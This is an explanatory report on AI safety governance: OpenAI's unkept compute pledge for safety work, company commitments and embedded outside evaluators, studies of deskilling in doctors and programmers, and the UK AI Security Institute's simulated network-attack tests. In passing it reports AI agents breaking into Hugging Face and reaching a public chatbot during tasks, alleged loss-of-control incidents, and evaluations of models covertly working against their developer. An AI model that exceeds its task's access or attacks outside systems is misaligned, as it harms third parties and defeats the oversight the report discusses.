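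In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage then got worse, because the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. One said the shortage had been just as bad from the start.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. As he left, he told colleagues he was counting on them to change the culture (Goldman, 2024). By August, nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

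Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They put more weight on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division so they would not work in isolation. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took that argument seriously but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work on the main models may well have more influence over them, but without a separate budget for safety, it is harder to tell whether safety work is getting its share.

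That summer, a group of senators asked in a letter whether OpenAI would honour its 20% pledge (U.S. Senate, 2024). The company said it would, over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman then wrote in a post that at least 20% would go to safety efforts "across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024). He presented this as what OpenAI had said all along.

Altman was partly right, since the 2023 announcement mentioned many teams. But it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and it described making current products such as ChatGPT safer as additional work. His version could count both. OpenAI seems to have broken the promise as its own team understood it. No one can yet say whether it will break the promise as written, because the four years run until July 2027 and the company never settled how to calculate the amount.

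### When computing power is the workforce

A safety team that couldn't get chips in 2024 still had 25 people who could think, write and complain, but automated researchers can't do anything without computing power. If a company runs 1,000 research agents and assigns 200 of them to safety, an executive who needs 150 for a product launch can cut safety research by three-quarters in an afternoon, because no one has to retrain or change jobs. The agents also won't resign and explain why in public, as Leike did.

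The low price of machine labour doesn't protect safety research either, because a company short of chips will compare an hour of an agent's work with what the same chips could earn elsewhere, not with a researcher's pay.

The same flexibility could help safety, because a worried company could move all 1,000 agents to safety work just as fast. Hobbhahn's hope that companies will use new systems for safety work first depends on them doing something like this while competitors keep going. A promise made beforehand is more likely to be kept then if it specifies an amount, names a person with the authority to spend it, includes a measure that outsiders can see, and carries a penalty for breaking it. The 2023 promise had a number but no schedule or public measure, and the people who led the research did not control the chips. When OpenAI broke the promise, it lost some staff and suffered some embarrassment.

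### The promises of 2026

Companies have since made other safety commitments, few of which mention computing power. The table applies the same test to them, but where a company promised an action, the test uses a condition instead of a quantity.

| Commitment | Quantity or condition | Who decides | What outsiders can see | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's former pledge to pause | Safeguards too weak for the model | Anthropic | The policy and its revisions | Criticism, which rewriting the policy can reduce |
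| OpenAI's safety cases | A training run likely to add much capability | OpenAI | What outside assessors may publish | None stated |
| METR's access at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk teams see | Anthropic sets the access, METR its findings | METR's reports, with some redactions | METR can object in public |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Set topics, some for only weeks | OpenAI and each assessor | Mostly reports on those topics | Apollo can report what OpenAI withheld |
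| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Each company | Whatever its auditor may publish | None in law |

Anthropic's pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which since September 2023 has required stronger safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic originally promised that before building models at one level of danger, it would define the next level and the tests to warn that models were approaching it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model under its level 3 protections without finishing that work for level 4. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original rule and that the current policy did define capability thresholds for level 4. Although the condition in the pledge to pause had been fairly clear, Anthropic was able to amend it, and version 3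 of the policy dropped the pledge in February 2026.

Companies paused some work in 2026 at their own discretion. In July OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company added tests and monitoring, then restored limited access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it says it lost ground to competitors as a result, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, a decision it says was unrelated to any incident, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.

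These pauses are better evidence of good faith than a written pledge, because they delay a company's training. But OpenAI paused after visible problems, including an agent that reached a public chatbot during a training task. Companies may not pause over a danger that hasn't yet caused an incident. Pausing a training run also doesn't oblige a company to use the idle chips for safety research.

Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman described safety cases in September. Before OpenAI starts a large training run that it expects to make a model much more capable, it now writes out an argument that the run will be safe. Altman said that earlier frameworks, including Anthropic's, had focused on the release of finished models. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's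 *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

On 1 December Altman and Brockman went further and proposed shared limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The 2023 promise had no shared measure of this kind. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step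 reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

### Outsiders inside the companies

The most useful of these commitments may be to host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access to its systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the idea in September, and Altman promised the same "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

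According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR began receiving such access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware and office space. They also have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over publication.

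Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, still needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, another evaluator, directly, and the two companies run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that other evaluators object to such commercial ties. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That amount is clearer than OpenAI's 20%, but it leaves the same questions about timing and what counts as safety.

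OpenAI signed up four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn runs, has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

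Apollo is allowed to publish unfavourable findings, but it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence before it can use what employees say. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, welcomes the work but says it falls well short of Altman's promise, partly because none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to give evaluators more access over time.

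OpenAI also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The leaders of several large AI companies signed the accord on 29 September and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and President Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". OpenAI's four agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but not the promise Altman had made 17 days earlier, so the company can point to the accord as an easier standard.

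### Would companies turn machine labour to safety?

Competition is the main reason to doubt OpenAI's promise. A company that gives a fifth of its agents to safety falls behind one that gives them all to making models more capable, unless the safety work brings enough benefit to make up the difference. OpenAI effectively concedes this by arguing for common standards so that careful companies don't lose out. The American government isn't pressing for restraint either. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports Altman's statement that pacing is worthwhile despite its disadvantages alongside Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins".

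However, companies need models that do as they are told. An agent that breaks into another firm is a legal problem and a poor product, and OpenAI has already had to stop work on its best models. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to use machine labour for monitoring and for making agents obey. They have less reason to research dangers that would appear only in later, more capable models, which is the work the Superalignment team was supposed to do.

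Employees can press for more computing power, and the departures of 2024 drew public attention to the shortfall. But speaking up is risky. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI fired three people in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. As AI agents take over more of the research, fewer people will be in a position to notice that a safety project has lost its computing power.

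Regulation could impose consequences that don't depend on anyone's courage. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal (2026) argued for mandatory independent audits. California sued the company in November, alleging 80 incidents involving a loss of control. OpenAI has asked Congress to impose safety requirements on the few largest developers. A legal duty to admit auditors would be harder to weaken than Altman's promise was, but it would protect research budgets only if the auditors also examined them.

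They could do this without exposing trade secrets, because an evaluator could report the share of computing power that goes to safety without revealing the total. Anthropic gives the sensitivity of its computing figures as one reason for showing them to evaluators instead of the public. OpenAI has until July 2027 to have an evaluator report on its old promise. It could state how much computing power it still owes and which work counts, name someone who can allocate it without quarterly approval, and let METR publish the result. If a shortfall then delayed the next large training run, executives would have a reason to leave the safety budget alone when chips were scarce.

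## Doctors and programmers: does relying on AI erode expertise?

Outside evaluators at an AI company are useful only if they can tell a good safety test from a bad one, and people usually learn that by building tests themselves. The senior colleague in the memo example probably spent years doing the analyst's job before she began checking it. If an agent takes over the analyst's 32 hours of work, the city saves money immediately, but in twenty years it may have nobody who can do the senior colleague's eight hours of checking.

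Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists, uses the word only for the loss of skills. That narrower definition covers the best-known study of doctors, which is about losing a skill, but not the best-known experiment on programmers, which is about never gaining one.

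### Experienced doctors without their software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. AI software can scan the video and mark suspicious spots.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors still did many procedures without it. The study compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with unaided ones from the three months after. It excluded each centre's first 100 procedures, when doctors were getting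 used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

Before the doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unaided procedures (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

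The physician Robert Wachter told Scientific American that even highly skilled professionals might get worse at their jobs as they come to depend on AI. That may be right, but AI wasn't the only thing that changed during the Polish colonoscopy study. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London urged caution for this reason in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people off their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the study's first period to 1,382 in the second, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors may also have hurried, but the study has no record of how long they spent looking. The largest drop in detection rate, about 12 percentage points, came at the centre with the highest starting rate, so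 part of it could be an unusually good autumn followed by a normal winter.

When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, fewer than the 28.4% they had found unaided in the autumn. In an earlier randomised trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the autumn rate to about 34%. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the software couldn't make up for it, or the patients were different, and an observational study like this one can't distinguish between the two explanations.

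A study of Norwegian doctors had a more reassuring result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before AI was introduced, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

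The two studies are less contradictory than they look. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian estimate allows for a final rate of roughly 23% to 31%, so it doesn't rule out a drop nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also got no measurable help from the AI, and they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

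Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation. The Polish study measured doctors' unaided work while they still used AI on other days, whereas theirs measured it after the AI had been permanently removed. If doctors look less carefully while they are used to having help, the effect could fade once the help stops. This seems more plausible than doctors with decades of experience forgetting in three months what an adenoma looks like. An eye-tracking experiment cited by both studies also found that doctors' eyes moved less when AI was marking polyps.

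Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their unaided detection did not decline, with the best detectors improving faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve over three years even without AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, rates the evidence that AI erodes doctors' unaided skill as a signal worth testing. Budzyń and two of his co-authors similarly describe their own study as a source of hypotheses.

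### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Half could use a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. Because the groups were assigned at random, differences between them are much easier to attribute to AI.

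The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the study. Their paper also reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Still, everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

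The gap was largest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. This weakens the case for training people to check a machine's code without first having them do the work themselves, because debugging is the skill they would need most.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers with AI into six groups.

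| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
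| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people who had no AI. The seven who asked only about concepts learned about as much as the unaided group and took no longer. But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so those curious enough to ask why the code works might have scored well anyway. Two people are also far too few to justify recommending the method they used.

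The trial was also short. The programmers took the quiz minutes after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they would remember a month later. They got a flat fee and had no particular reason to remember Trio. Someone who learned little the first time could still learn it the next time they used it. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, since people who don't even have to write questions have less reason to think about the problem.

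Other studies have found similar effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation (2026)* reviews a randomised trial with about a thousand secondary-school students. Access to a plain GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. *When the Scaffold Stays On (2026)* followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests that doesn't enforce limits on AI. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite competitions that test people without AI. Among recent entrants who reached one of these competitions, a larger increase in these signs was associated with better results without AI. The likely reason is that qualifying filters out people who let AI replace their practice, leaving those who use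 it to practise better.

### Fewer places to learn

Young people can't learn on the job if they aren't hired. In August 2026, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their "Canaries" study and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

Remote work, rather than AI, may explain why companies hire fewer novices for jobs exposed to AI. Most work that AI can do happens at a computer, so people can also do much of it from home. A company whose senior staff are at home may find it harder to train novices and so hire fewer of them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing novice hiring for exposed jobs at companies that brought people back to the office with hiring for the same jobs at companies that didn't.

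Wu's finding that graduate unemployment has not spiked is also evidence against a general collapse, but it doesn't contradict the Stanford result. Suppose one graduate in ten would normally go into the most exposed jobs, and 19% fewer graduates now get those jobs. About 2% of graduates then need other work. If half of them find it, graduate unemployment rises by only about one percentage point. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed, but isn't learning to review code.

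Whether AI or remote work is responsible makes little difference to the supply of expertise. The shortage would also take a long time to show. The Polish doctors had practiced for an average of 27.6 years, and a profession that stopped training people today could rely for a decade or two on experts who learned before AI. If better supervisors get much more out of machine researchers, as the multiplicative model assumes, discovering the shortage late would do a lot of harm.

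### What might preserve the skill

The usual proposal for preserving skill is regular practice without AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend scheduled periods with the software off, in routine work or simulation. In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors compare doctors with airline pilots, whose manual flying suffered from too much automation. This comparison is better evidence that automation erodes skill than that regular practice without it prevents the loss. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still worked without AI in 648 of 1,382 procedures, nearly half, yet their unaided detection fell. If the software caused the fall, alternating days gave them little protection. The Norwegian doctors had a long unbroken period without AI and showed no clear loss, so longer blocks may work better, but no trial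 has compared them with alternating days.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. This is probably the better idea to start with, because it costs little and a hospital that doesn't do it can't know whether it has a problem.

Practice without AI also needs enforcing. In the first pilot of the programmer trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. A company that only asks its trainees to work without AI on Fridays should expect similar noncompliance, and a supervised exam would be more reliable.

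Another option is to give people AI in stages, after they have learned the basics. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, and using AI didn't measurably harm them. But the study didn't compare them with doctors who had used AI from the first day. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that the software helps such doctors while it is on. The paper named their later performance without the software as the priority for future research. The evidence for staging is thin, but staging seems a sensible default where mistakes are serious.

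The evidence is better for changing what the AI does. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reviews a 968-person trial in which people practised empathetic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. Their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a large effect. Most workplaces use AI the other way round, with the AI doing the work and a person checking it. An employer could try the trial's approach cheaply. For example, the city could have its new analyst draft every fifth memo by hand and let the agent criticise it.

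General training about AI's weaknesses looks less promising. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by the model's wrong advice. People who know that a machine makes mistakes may not recognise one, so they probably need practice on actual errors, which supervisors could provide by planting a few. If the city put one false figure into a memo each month, the senior colleague would get practice and her manager would learn how often she catches the error.

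### Which skills can go

Few people regret that calculators have made them worse at long division. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that what looks like deskilling may be "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a task less because a tool does it reliably, and attend more to other parts. A doctor who spends less effort scanning each frame might examine more of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the software is unavailable, degraded or misleading.

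They are right that professions shouldn't preserve every skill, but the condition is harder to meet than it sounds. It assumes that people can still recognize misleading machine output after they stop doing the task themselves. The debugging scores suggest that beginners, at least, develop that ability by doing the task.

A simple test of whether people can let a skill fade is whether anyone would notice the machine's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because a quick search or AI query can correct a mistake in syntax. Programmers can therefore let their knowledge of syntax fade. A mathematician can leave the routine steps of a formal proof to Lean, which rejects invalid ones. But a missed adenoma can go unnoticed. The patient goes home reassured, and if the adenoma turns into cancer years later, nobody may connect the cancer to the missed diagnosis.

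Institutions can sometimes detect errors in AI-supported work without relying on individual experts. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which would have risen if the AI-supported readings had missed more cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. As long as someone keeps counting these cancers, radiologists can probably read fewer scans safely. However, the count takes years and would not reveal a fault that affects only a small group of women.

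An expert quoted by Science Media Centre imagined two sides of a dispute over the Polish study. One side argues that lost skill doesn't matter if doctors find more cancer. The other replies that a biased AI without supervision could make its mistakes on a massive scale. Both could be right about different hospitals. The first argument is strong where a registry would reveal the AI's mistakes, but weak where only the doctor could.

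The test is harder to apply when the machine is better than the person checking it. In a trial of diagnosis from written cases, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This was only one trial, and it didn't involve real patients, but it suggests that doctors rejected or failed to use a good deal of correct advice. A checker who overrules the machine when it is right can do as much harm as one who never overrules it, so employers who plant errors should also count how often people reject sound work.

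## The UK AI Security Institute: building government expertise early

Governments need staff who can check an AI company's claim that its next model is safe to release. Those staff need experience testing many earlier models, which they can't gain in the weeks before a release. Britain started hiring for this work in 2023, when the best models still failed most of the tests it wanted to run.

In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, and the technology investor Ian Hogarth soon became its chair. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of Rishi Sunak's AI summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and told it to concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias or freedom of speech. It has now worked under three prime ministers from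 two parties, and its focus on security probably made it easier for each of them to keep.

AISI is part of the civil service, as a directorate of the science department. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, which implies that AISI has about $80 million a year. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

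AISI pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical talent into government. Part of the attraction is presumably the chance to test models that almost nobody outside the companies has seen. Developers give AISI this access voluntarily, and AISI could not demand it unless Parliament passed a law.

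### A simulated attack in 32 steps

One of AISI's main tests is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that AISI's staff built. The model starts with access to the network and has to get sensitive data out of a protected internal database. To do this, it must explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar software functions. The staff divided the attack into 32 steps and estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

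In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model works as an agent with standard security tools and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Software condenses the record of the model's earlier work so that it can keep going. The 32 steps form nine milestones, and the model gets credit for each one it reaches, so an attempt that fails halfway still yields a result.

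In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. A model that completes the attack 45% of the time in the long run would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and in six or more about as often. The later version also solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not solved, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

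In a long attack, a small improvement in a model's success rate at each step can greatly increase its chance of finishing. Suppose every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at 96.3% of steps will complete all 32 about 30% of the time (0.963 to the 32nd power). At 98.4% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time. This calculation is simplified, since real agents can retry a step, but it helps explain why a model can go from never finishing to finishing often within months.

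The Last Ones was also an easy target because no defenders were watching the network and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access.

AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack path. Its staff predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models released that year had solved it.

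| Simulation | Model | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
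| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 worth of tokens, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions of these models. Mathur also reports, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, that a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it did not give them login details. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models could break in from outside, which AISI plans to test separately. AISI ran every attempt without internet access, a sensible precaution given that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July.

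### From eight months to 4.7

AISI uses a separate set of shorter tasks to estimate how fast these abilities are growing. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI defines a model's time horizon much as METR does, but with a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. If d is the doubling time in months, the horizon after t months is:

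horizon = starting horizon × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was every 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow in two years to about two hours at the first rate and about nine hours at the second. A department that had planned its computer security around the November estimate would have had to redo its plan three months later.

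Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a faster trend or a single jump, largely because its tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, so AISI could not find where it would start to fail.

The estimate had other weaknesses. AISI timed experts on only slightly over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It also fitted the curve to few models, though the 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them was left out. METR's software tasks, which AISI didn't design, gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

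The token limit makes the horizons too low. AISI keeps it because the models would otherwise succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. This is reasonable for tracking a trend, but an attacker with money would not face the same limit.

### What the early start made possible

AISI began tracking models' cyber abilities in 2023. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Those results looked dull at the time, but they gave AISI a trend to compare the new model with. A team that started in April 2026 could have rerun some of the older models, but it would still have had to design the tasks and find experts to time on them.

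Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, AISI's free software for testing AI models. Like Mathlib, Inspect stays useful when a new model arrives, and AISI can improve it without any company's permission.

AISI has also compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of the best closed models. It found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the current gap holds, people could be running an open model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities, and without its safeguards, by the spring of 2027. This estimate is probably more useful to a government than any single test score, because it gives a rough date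 by which defences have to improve.

After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The centre had advised AISI on its harder simulations, so it did not have to rely solely on a company's description of the danger.

AISI's advice also reaches the top of government quickly. On 30 November, AISI published its two directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also saw no reliable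 evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham repeated both the warning and the uncertainty.

AISI can automate some of its checking, since Inspect lets one model grade another's answers. It is harder to tell how much AI helps the staff with slower work, such as designing a network like Zero Energy. AISI has good reason to want that help, because one test took five months to build and a model could solve it overnight. But if a model helps build a test, AISI has to make sure that a later version of that model doesn't have an advantage on the test.

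### What AISI can't make anyone do

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until American agencies had reviewed them. An official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). Anthropic had already kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, saying it was available only to certain US organisations. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) describes this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

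The administration reversed its request in October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported. The gap had lasted 17 days, which is short compared with a doubling time of several months but could be all the time available to test a model before its release. AISI had at least been able to test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it.

Depending on goodwill could also affect what AISI publishes, since a tester that needs to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. There is no sign of this in the Zero Energy report, which was probably uncomfortable reading for OpenAI. But outsiders would struggle to tell if AISI had left a criticism out.

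Keeping staff may be the more lasting problem. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend on AI safety, in an average year, at least roughly two and a half times AISI's whole budget. Every person AISI trains to test models becomes more valuable to companies like these. The public still gains something if a former civil servant runs a company's safety tests well, but ministers lose an adviser who has no stake in the result.

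Nobody has to act on what AISI finds. If AISI shows that a model with its safeguards off breaks into a well-protected network every time, the company can still release the model. Nobody has to act on the findings of evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI either, though these evaluators can see more than AISI of what happens before a model is finished.

AISI's American counterpart has less money but a stronger position, because it belongs to the government whose request interrupted AISI's access. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers that Britain, which built up expertise first, has not yet given AISI. Under the EU's AI Act, the office can demand information about general-purpose models, run its own evaluations,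 and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers will be of little use unless the office also has people who know what to ask for and can tell when an answer is incomplete.

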